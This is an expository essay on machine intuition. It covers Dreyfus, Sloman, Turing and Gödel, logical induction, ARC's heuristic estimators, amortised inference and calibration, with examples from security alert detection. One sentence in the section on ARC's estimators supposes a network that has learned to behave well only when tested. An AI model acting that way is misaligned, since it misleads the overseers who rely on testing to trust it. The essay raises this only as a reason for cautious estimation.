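The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research for decades, often with his brother Stuart. The brothers described how adults acquire a skill in five stages. In the first, according to *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004), an instructor breaks the task into features that a beginner can recognise out of context. A new security analyst, for example, might learn to report any transfer of more than a gigabyte after midnight. Experts no longer rely on such rules, and the introduction to an *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) describes their responses as intuitive, situational and bodily. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) discusses the brothers' claim that when things go normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" but do what normally works.

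In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that programs built from facts and rules were failing, perhaps because common sense is a skill rather than a theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how typical ones behave, and how to handle them, without learning any principles of physics. The brothers were interested in neural networks because these might also produce intelligent behaviour without a theory.

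The Dreyfuses doubted that a trained network would generalise as people do. It has to treat a new case as the same type as some of its examples, but the examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. People mostly share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. The Dreyfuses thought that to acquire this sense from its own experience, a network would need to share human needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body that can get hurt.

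Unlike the argument from experience, this one predicts mistakes. If every attack in a training set happened at night and sent data to an unfamiliar address, a network could learn to look for either feature, and nothing in the examples would show that the hour was a coincidence. In its strong form, the prediction has not held up. Ding and colleagues cite a network without a body that plays chess at grandmaster level, and language models now deal sensibly with a huge variety of new cases. But developers still can't assume that a network has learned the feature they intended.

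Writers in cultural studies have a broader complaint. Johanssen and Wang quote Carolyn Pedwell, who describes intuition as embodied experience before, or beyond, its translation into analytical categories. In Pedwell's view, treating intuition as measurable information processing leaves out much of what the word used to cover, including bodily feeling and the way a person's history shapes a response. Johanssen and Wang make a similar criticism of engineers who try to turn intuition into code. They also collected 29 online articles about "artificial intuition" and discuss seven of them. Some of the seven were by writers who hoped that intuition would make AI more human or even let it surpass people. The sample is too small to show how common these hopes are.

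This complaint matters in practice because a machine can only use what somebody has turned into data. A border system might receive a passport record and a few typed answers, while the officer also hears a traveller hesitate and sees a child pull away from an adult. But the extra information may do harm, because an officer's trained response can contain prejudice as well as skill. Airport officers who watched passengers for signs of stress had little evidence that the signs meant anything.

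### Reasoning with maps and levers

Sloman (1971), in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that intuition might be a kind of valid reasoning that doesn't use statements. At the time, leading AI researchers wanted programs to choose actions by deriving sentences in a formal language. Sloman gave the example of a circle A inside a circle B, with a circle C outside B. If the circles stand for groups of people, anyone can see that A and C have no members in common. In another example, a string running over a pulley connects two levers, and an arrow shows which way one is moving. Many people can see at once which way the other must move, though some need to picture the positions in between.

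In logic, an inference is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Sloman extended the idea to diagrams and models. Representations R₁ to Rₙ entail another representation R if their structure and the rules for interpreting them guarantee that R represents every situation that R₁ to Rₙ all represent. He proposed that philosophers who talk of "seeing" or "intuiting" a connection are referring obscurely to validity in this wider sense.

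Sloman called maps and pictures analogical, because relations between their parts represent relations between parts of the thing they depict. Logical formulas work differently, and he called them Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege. If a guard walks from one gate to another, a person can update a map by moving one dot, but would have to change the whole of a written list of the guard's distance from every door. Analogical representations are less general, however, since no single kind of map could represent politics, music and chemistry. Sloman didn't explain how to program the ability to use them. In the later *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations*, he still considered the distinction important, though perhaps less so for the AI problems of the day than he had once thought.

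If Sloman was right, a judgement without stated steps may be correct because something inside the system has the same structure as the situation, and not just because the system has learned how often things go together. Ding and colleagues mention networks that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had given them one. This is at least reminiscent of Sloman's maps. You can't tell from a probability alone whether it came from such a representation, from a superficial association or from several hidden steps within one run.

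### Five criteria and five machines

These views suggest five possible criteria for intuition: it is learned from experience, involves no stated steps, works on new cases, draws on the whole pattern and is felt. The table applies them to five machines, with an experienced nurse for comparison. The lookup table is a hand-compiled list of exact copies of known fraudulent emails. The spam filter has learned a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a message.

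| | Learned from experience | No stated steps | Works on new cases | Draws on the whole pattern | Is felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | No | Only as an exact match | No evidence |
| Simple spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No evidence |
| Chess network without search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Language model answering at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
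| Same model after written reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No evidence |

Requiring a system to have learned from experience rules out the handmade list, but this criterion concerns the system's history rather than its abilities. If a programmer typed in a trained network's weights by luck, the resulting network would give the same answers without having learned anything. The criterion also fits badly with philosophers' examples, since nobody needs years of practice to see that a square can't have five sides. A model's history still matters to a security user, because the training examples indicate which cases the model is likely to handle well.

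The absence of stated steps is too weak a criterion on its own, since the lookup table and every smoke alarm would meet it. It does distinguish the last two rows, where the same model with the same weights passes in one and fails in the other. Intuition in this sense is a property of a particular judgement, and one model can make both intuitive and non-intuitive judgements. The two kinds aren't completely separate, since each word of the written reasoning comes from a single run of the model.

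The requirement to handle new cases rules out a lookup table, which fails as soon as a fraudster changes one letter. But it would meet the requirement with a small change, if it also flagged any new email close enough to one on the list. The result would then depend on what "close" means, which is the Dreyfuses' problem of what counts as the same type.

Only the whole-pattern criterion separates the spam filter from the chess network. One way to make it precise is to ask whether the effect of one cue depends on another. Suppose a login is suspicious if it comes from abroad while the employee is at home, or from the home country while the employee is abroad. Let x₁ be 1 for a foreign login and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the employee is abroad and 0 otherwise. A filter that adds up separate weights computes

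score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The two suspicious cases score b + w₁ and b + w₂, while the two harmless ones score b and b + w₁ + w₂. Each pair adds up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so no choice of weights can put both suspicious cases above a threshold and both harmless ones below it. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives 1 for the suspicious cases and 0 for the harmless ones, because its last term depends on both inputs together.

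Hardly anyone would call that short formula intuitive, so drawing on the whole pattern must be a matter of degree. Drawing on more of the pattern also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Goldberg's formulas for imitating clinicians only added up weighted test scores, yet they were more accurate than the clinicians.

The last criterion has the same entry for every machine, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The other criteria in the table support a functional definition of machine intuition as a trained capacity to judge new cases without intermediate text. By this definition, the spam filter has a little intuition and the chess network has much more.

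### What a security user needs to know

Suppose two detectors flag exactly the same connections, but one of them has experiences. A company would catch the same attacks and investigate the same false alarms with either. If a machine could suffer, its owners might have duties towards it, but its alerts would be no more accurate.

Bengson thinks that an intuition can justify a belief without needing justification itself, as seeing a red wall does, so he might object that experience matters to reliability after all. But this kind of justification helps only the person who has the intuition. A shift manager doesn't share the analyst's experience, so has to find out how often the analyst's judgements have been right, just as with a machine's.

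Feelings can affect judgement indirectly, through what a person stands to lose. A fire commander who may die in a collapsing house has a strong reason to take a vague worry seriously. Sun considers the lack of such motives a serious gap in current AI. A detector's designers have to compensate for it, for example by setting a lower alert threshold for a hospital's life-support network than for its canteen.

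The dispute about bodies and common sense matters more to a buyer because it concerns errors that a test can reveal. If the known attacks all happened at night, the buyer can collect some daytime attacks and some harmless night-time transfers, then check which the detector flags. To address the complaint about measurement, experienced staff can review the detector's inputs and list anything they rely on that is missing, such as a phone call from a colleague who is about to move a large file.

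## Can a formal system do the work of intuition?

A mathematical definition of intuition would be easier to test than loose criteria such as "draws on the whole pattern". Mathematics is a natural place to look for one because its rules of reasoning are unusually explicit. Early in the 20th century, some mathematicians hoped to write down a finite set of rules that would settle every question in the subject, which would have made intuition unnecessary. This turned out to be impossible. More recent work aims only to give rules for making a sensible guess when nobody has a proof.

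### Intuition and ingenuity

Alan Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. He defined intuition as making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", and said these judgements are often but not always correct. For example, someone may see that a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, as 60 does into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. A detailed proof of this still relies on intuitive judgements, but they are harder to doubt than the original claim.

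Ingenuity is the skill of arranging statements, and perhaps drawings, so that intuition has only easy steps left to judge. A formal system divides ingenuity from intuition more sharply. It consists of a fixed set of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them. The rules determine in advance which steps are valid, so a mathematician mostly needs ingenuity to choose among them. Turing observed that patience could replace even this ingenuity, because a machine could list every theorem that follows from the axioms and the mathematician would only have to wait for the right one.

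Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* quotes a letter of about 1940 in which Turing wondered whether "inspiration", the word his colleague Max Newman preferred, would be better than "intuition". He decided to keep "intuition".

### What Gödel proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorem, which ended the hope of replacing intuition with rules. The theorem applies to any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it can't prove every true statement about whole numbers.

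Gödel's first step was to give every formula a number. In Turing's version, an opening bracket has the code 1, a closing bracket 2 and the letter a 5, so "(a)" has the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² = 12,150. Because a number has only one set of prime factors, anyone can work back from 12,150 to the symbols. This turns questions about formulas and proofs into questions about numbers, which the system can express.

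Gödel could then construct an arithmetical statement, G, that is true if and only if the system can't prove G. If the system did prove G, the proof would be a definite string of symbols, so the system could also confirm by calculation that the proof exists. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

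Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The system can reproduce the argument about G, so it can prove that if it is consistent, G is true. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent system. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

### Adding axioms stage by stage

Turing asked how far a mathematician could get by enlarging the system again and again. Given a system L, the next system, L₁, adds an axiom of the form "if L proves F, then F" for each formula F. When F is an obvious falsehood, such as "0 does not equal 0", the axiom amounts to the claim that L is consistent, which L couldn't prove. L₂ adds the same kind of axioms about L₁, and so on. A system at stage ω follows all of these and combines everything they can prove, and the next system is at stage ω + 1. The labels are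 ordinals, numbers that continue the count after infinitely many steps, and ω is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers.

A machine needs a finite recipe for each stage. Turing wrote these recipes as formulas, which logicians now call ordinal notations. Each works much like a short computer program that generates the earlier stages in order. A faulty notation might make a stage depend on itself, and no mechanical test can separate all the valid notations from the faulty ones.

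With these notations Turing proved a partial completeness theorem. It covers every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a machine can carry out the test on any given number. For each such statement, there is a notation for stage ω + 1 whose system proves it. Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, has this form. It says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2, and a machine could check the possible solutions one at a time.

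The trick in the proof is to use Turing's method to build a notation that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and checks one possible solution to Fermat's equation at each count. If it never finds one, it counts forever and is a proper notation for ω. If it found one, it would turn back and refer to itself, and the system at that stage would have an axiom asserting its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system is inconsistent. But the system at the next stage has an axiom that the previous one is consistent. It can therefore prove that the notation never turns back, which means that Fermat's equation has no solution.

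This apparent proof of Fermat's last theorem takes little work, but it relies on the axiom at the final stage, which is trustworthy only if the notation is valid. The notation is valid only if Fermat's equation has no solution. Turing pointed this out and called the completeness theorem "of no value", because anyone who accepts the notation has already assumed the result. The mathematician still needs intuition, but now to recognise a valid notation, which can be just as hard as judging the theorem directly.

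Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, considers the results equivocal and thinks they may have disappointed Turing. But they left him with a clear idea of what a partly intuitive logic should be like. It should show which steps use intuition and which are mechanical, and put as little strain on intuition as possible. Above all, it should reliably give correct results whenever the intuitive steps are correct. A security team could ask much the same of a system that combines a fast model with fixed rules. The geographer Louise Amoore has since taken up Turing's distinction in her work on algorithms.

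### Lucas, Penrose and the limits of machines

Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, describes Turing's work on ordinals as a study of the mind when it sees that an unprovable statement is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this ability shows that the mind isn't a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. Suppose someone claims that a machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can. The machine's output corresponds to a formal system, which can't prove its own Gödel statement if it is consistent. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine.

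The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning only shows that if S is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true, and S can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that S is consistent, and a system that captured everything a person can prove would probably be far too complicated for that person to check. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Turing declined to rely on one of his own ordinal logics because nobody knew whether the system it was based on proved only truths.

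Defenders of Lucas and Penrose can answer that mathematicians' considered conclusions are consistent, even if their first thoughts aren't. That may be so, but the argument requires mathematicians to know that all the considered conclusions they could ever reach are consistent.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would matter little for security models. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, and a model that rates a connection as 83% likely to be an attack isn't proving anything. A model could also give a high probability to a Gödel statement, though it could be wrong, as a mathematician's hunch could be.

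### Betting on mathematics

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement long before they can prove it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had a lot of evidence but no proof at the time. We can't use ordinary probability theory to work out how confident people should have been in 2016. Under its laws, if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Any provable statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed these laws would have to be as sure of every provable conjecture as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone found a proof.

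Garrabrant and colleagues treat degrees of belief as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow but reliable program publishes more theorems every day. The traders are also programs, and each one reads past and present prices and produces an order such as "buy three shares in A and sell two in B". If A costs 40 cents and B costs 30, this order costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents.

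The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader exploits the prices if it can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Classical arguments for the laws of probability rest on a stricter standard, that no combination of bets should guarantee a profit. A reasoner with limited time can't meet that standard in mathematics, but it may be able to avoid mistakes that others could detect efficiently.

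By Gödel's theorem, some statements will never be proved or disproved, but logical induction can still put a value on shares in them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that it values a trader's shares in every combination of truths and falsehoods that fits the theorems proved so far, rather than only by what a theorem prover will eventually prove. A share in a statement and a share in its negation are together worth exactly $1 in every such combination. If the two prices kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could keep buying both and gain 10 cents each time. The total must therefore approach $1, even if neither statement is ever proved.

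Statements can also refer to their own prices. Suppose a statement is true if and only if its share costs less than 50 cents. Traders should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, so no price seems stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

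### A distant digit of pi

One example is the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The digits look random, although a computer with enough time could work out any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the digits' positions with the fast-growing Ackermann function. On the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out. The assumption here is that there is no quick way to predict digits this far along.

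If the prices of these claims stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each of a batch of claims, wait for the slow program to settle them, and then sell more. For every 1,000 claims, it would collect $150. If about 100 of the digits were 7s, it would pay out about $100 and keep $50. Its profit would grow without limit as it repeated this. If the prices stayed at 5 cents, a different trader could profit by buying. Only a price of 10 cents would prevent both from profiting, so the prices must approach 10 cents. But if there were an efficient way to predict the digits, some trader would use it, and each price would have to move towards zero or a dollar.

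The prices can also come to reflect a pattern in provable statements before the proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe a new one he couldn't yet check. In the long run, the prices are coherent and, with some qualifications, calibrated.

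Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets their criterion, but they call it "ultimately impractical". Each day, it combines a growing collection of traders into one and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. This search is very inefficient, and the algorithm has no way of deciding which questions to prioritise. Its guarantees also concern only what happens eventually, so the prices for pi could be absurd for the first trillion days without violating the criterion. An officer who receives a missile warning has only minutes to assess it.

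### The presumption of independence

A logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of prices that meets their criterion, needs a history of settled statements to learn from. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a kind of guess that needs no history. If you know how likely two events are, but nothing about how they are related, a reasonable guess is

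P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

You should revise this guess if you later notice a connection between A and B.

About one in ten numbers near 10,000 is prime. If whether x is prime had no bearing on whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in 100 times, which suggests about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, which could easily be chance. The same calculation also suggests about one pair for x and x + 1, but there are none, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For x and x + 2, the dependence makes a pair more likely, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the long-run estimate for x and x + 2 by about 30%.

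A similar mistake could be dangerous in a warning system. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two missile sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. Then an engineer points out that sunlight reflecting off clouds causes half of the first sensor's false alarms and always sets off the second sensor too. The daily chance of a double false alarm is therefore at least 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate, even though each sensor's false alarm rate is the same as before.

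Christiano and colleagues try to formalise such reasoning by comparing it to proof checking. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement if the proof isn't valid. A heuristic estimator would take a statement or quantity and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess. Its guesses should add up correctly and be consistent with proofs. They shouldn't change when somebody repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one, and the estimator should presume independence unless an argument gives a reason to expect a connection.

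These requirements are surprisingly hard to meet. One simple rule is to guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that the arguments prove possible. If A and B might each be true or false, there are four combinations, and the rule gives each a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all their requirements. A follow-up project also ran into difficulties, even with small, simple sets of arguments. According to *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations for heuristic estimators*, the project left open how to formalise the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable.

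Valid arguments could mislead even a good estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who knows all three values can deliberately mislead the estimator this way by proving only A's value. An intruder could likewise delete everything from a computer's log except true, reassuring entries.

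### Estimating what a network will do

All three researchers were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In 2025, according to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC took on the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same time would. This could help most with rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million trials are enough to roughly estimate all three probabilities, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that figure by waiting for the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸ trials.

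ARC reported progress that year on several problems, including estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then presented a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights. The method works forward from the known distribution of inputs, without running any actual input through the network. At each layer, it approximates the units' average outputs, how the outputs vary together and, where more accuracy is needed, finer details of their distribution.

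Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, their method takes time proportional to n/ε², while random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Here n is the number of units in each layer and ε is the typical error. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions, but their tests used a more common type. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

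The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method depends on the weights being random, as they are before training, and gets worse as the number of layers grows. In practice, the method is also often slower than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic. Trained networks are much harder to analyse. The Center's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with 8 to 1,408 adjustable numbers as challenging to understand fully. Nobody can yet use these methods to calculate from a commercial detector's weights how often it will miss an attack.

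### What the formal accounts leave out

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, explains that ARC's estimators are designed never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Its example is the question of whether more numbers below 2³⁰, which is about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1, a sampling estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator treats the unchecked numbers as balancing out, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

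This caution makes sense if a network might have learned to behave well only when tested. But nurses, fire commanders and trained detectors all rely on new cases resembling old ones. The same caution would stop an analyst from learning that a certain traffic pattern usually means an attack.

Logical induction allows learning from cases, because a trader can profit from any efficiently detectable pattern until the prices reflect it. It gives a precise meaning to a provisional belief, but its algorithm is far too slow. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would rely on heuristic arguments only after they had predicted well in practice, so it wouldn't automatically respond to a good new one. A heuristic estimator would revise its estimate at once, as a good analyst does on hearing that the company has just moved its files to a new cloud service. However, nobody has built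 a general heuristic estimator.

A trained neural network is fast and learns from cases, but it comes with neither kind of guarantee. None of these approaches fully provides the ability to tell interesting topics from others, which Turing mentioned only in a footnote but called the most important of all. He could leave it out because he was only concerned with whether statements are true, but an analyst with 1,000 alerts and time to investigate 20 needs it to choose which ones to investigate.

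## How can a good fast judgement be defined in numbers?

A narrow definition of good fast judgement is enough to test a trained detector, without a general theory of guessing. The definition can take its standard for a good answer from probability theory.

### A working definition

The definition starts with a function f. It takes evidence x and a question q with k possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer:

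f(x, q) = (p₁, …, pₖ), where p₁ + … + pₖ = 1.

The evidence might be a record of network traffic, and the question whether it belongs to an attack. AgentBull's System One model takes evidence and a question in this way. According to Ding and colleagues, the question can be true-or-false, a choice between up to 255 named options, or a scale with two to ten levels. Listing the possible answers in advance makes the model's answer easy to score.

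The function must also work within a fixed limit on computation. A single run of the network, without generating text or searching, is a better limit than a number of seconds, because a fast computer could search through thousands of possibilities in that time.

Next, the function must come from training on cases, which rules out a handmade list. Finally, it must do well on new cases. Let S be a penalty that depends on the stated probabilities and the true answer y. The function is good enough if

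average of S(f(x, q), y) over new cases ≤ s,

where the user chooses the standard s. A sensible minimum is to beat a program that knows only the base rate and gives every case the same probability.

By this definition, intuition can be good only for a particular setting, since a detector might meet the standard on one company's traffic but not on another's.

### The slow answer

Suppose a company gets an alert whenever a computer makes three large transfers in one night. The cause is either a backup or a thief, and thieves cause 10% of the alerts. Each transfer has an 80% chance of going to an unfamiliar address if the cause is a thief, and a 20% chance if it is a backup. For a given cause, where one transfer goes doesn't affect the chances for the others. The figures are invented.

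Bayes' rule gives the probability of a thief after we have seen the evidence:

P(thief | evidence) = P(evidence | thief) P(thief) / [P(evidence | thief) P(thief) + P(evidence | backup) P(backup)].

If all three transfers went to unfamiliar addresses, the thief's term is 0.8³ × 0.1 = 0.0512 and the backup's is 0.2³ × 0.9 = 0.0072. The probability of a thief is therefore 0.0512/0.0584, or about 88%. With two unfamiliar addresses it is 31%, and with one it is 3%.

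This calculation is short because there are only two causes. Ishita Dasgupta's thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient may have any combination of N conditions, which makes 2ᴺ possibilities. If any combination of 30 things could be wrong with a computer, applying Bayes' rule would mean adding up more than a billion terms for each alert.

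### Amortised inference

Amortised inference means training a network in advance to output directly what would otherwise need a long calculation for each case. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes it as doing computation early so that later answers are fast. The training may take a lot of computation, but the same training serves all the cases that follow.

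Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for something similar in people. They told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing officers in a military hierarchy. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if his superior defected, and a 30% chance if his superior stayed loyal. Participants then judged whether particular officers would defect. One hard question included an easier one as a step. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.28 among people who got the easier one first, and no significant correlation among those who got it afterwards. In a second experiment, people also answered the hard question faster if the easier one came first. These results suggest that people store conclusions and reuse them, though the experiments don't show how.

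Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, used a neural network instead of stored answers. In the company's case, their kind of training would work as follows. A program picks a cause at random, choosing "thief" 10% of the time, and simulates three transfers. The network receives only the transfers and outputs a probability for each cause. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce the average penalty

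L(θ) = average of −ln p_θ(true cause | evidence).

The penalty is small if the network gave the true cause a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. When all three addresses are unfamiliar, the cause is a thief in 88% of simulations. An output of 88% for "thief" then has an average penalty of 0.37, compared with 0.46 for an output of 70% and 0.58 for 99%. The network has the lowest average penalty when it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, although nobody has calculated that answer for it.

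Le and colleagues show that this holds in general. Apart from a constant, L(θ) equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the network's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they match. The network in their system only proposes likely explanations, and a slower procedure then weights each one by how well it fits the original probabilities.

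### Cases unlike the training set

Every simulated alert in the example involves exactly three transfers, so a network could get them all right by counting unfamiliar addresses and ignoring the total number of transfers. The last two rows of the table show what happens to such a network if the company starts waiting for six transfers or if thefts become much rarer.

| Transfers | Unfamiliar addresses | Alerts caused by thieves | Bayes' rule | Trained network |
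|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 6% | 88% |

With six transfers, the three familiar addresses cancel out the three unfamiliar ones, so the probability should return to the base rate of 10%. Nothing in its training required the network to learn this. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) says that a trained network approximates the Bayes rule of its training simulator, "not a universally optimal one".

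A network can also be inaccurate on familiar kinds of cases, because it uses the same weights for all of them. *Hybrid predictive coding* uses the term "amortisation gap" for the accuracy this loses compared with working out each case separately. Training reduces the average error, so common cases count for more than rare ones. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) notes that the choice of training cases is somewhat arbitrary and determines which cases the network prioritises. A developer who cares most about rare attacks can simulate more of them, but must then correct for the inflated base rate.

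In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) think that the same limits explain some human errors. Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a description of a man called Jack, who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They told some participants that Jack came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. Both sets of participants put the probability that he was an engineer at around a half. In other studies, people took account of base rates but gave too little weight to new evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that people learn to rely on whichever kind of information has usually been useful. In an experiment, they could produce either error by changing the mix of questions.

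*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that read a table of examples and classify new rows in one run. The researchers compared the networks' answers with nearly exact Bayesian answers, computed from 24 long random simulations per task. The networks came very close on average, but the errors were concentrated in a few inputs. With 1,024 or more examples in the table, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the total error, and most of these inputs were near the boundary between the two classes. When the researchers multiplied the input values by up to three, taking them outside the usual training range, the networks' answers were further from the Bayesian ones.

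Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks separately and found that they disagreed on a small share of cases, and that averaging their outputs improved the predictions. A user can look for disagreement without knowing the right answers, but this check can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. If all of them had been trained only on alerts with three transfers, they might all output 88% for an alert with six.

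### Calibration

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the correct probability for a single alert. We can only compare stated probabilities with what happened in many cases. A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(threat | model states p) = p.

If it gives a probability of 30% to each of 1,000 connections, about 300 of them should be attacks.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of real threats, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases. Suppose a model gives 800 connections a probability of 10%, and 5% of them are attacks. It gives another 200 a probability of 80%, and 60% of them are attacks. The expected calibration error is

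0.8 × |0.05 − 0.10| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.08.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that sorting cases into bins never increases the measured error, and can make it far too low. For example, half the connections in a bin might get a probability of 2% but be attacks 18% of the time, while the other half get 18% but are attacks 2% of the time. The average stated probability and the share of attacks are both 10%, so the measured error is zero, even though every probability is wrong by 16 percentage points and the model gives the riskier group the lower probability.

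A program can also be calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program is perfectly calibrated if it always states the base rate. On the invented network with 100 attacks among 100,000 connections, it would give every connection a probability of 0.1%, which wouldn't help an analyst. Even a skilled model can be calibrated overall and wrong about individual cases. Hülskamp and colleagues' networks were well calibrated, but with 4,096 examples, more than a third of their outputs lay outside the range of all 24 simulations.

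Developers can often correct a model that is too confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found poor calibration in several types of network and recommended temperature scaling as a simple remedy. This method divides the log-odds of the stated probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number chosen on separate test cases. If that number is 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%. The order of the cases stays the same, so the model is no better at separating attacks from harmless traffic. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image classifiers were both accurate and well calibrated, so buyers have to measure calibration for each model.

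### Proper scoring rules

A single score can reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is t, the expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)².

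The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when p = t. Suppose a traveller has a 30% chance of carrying something forbidden. Stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 0% gives 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

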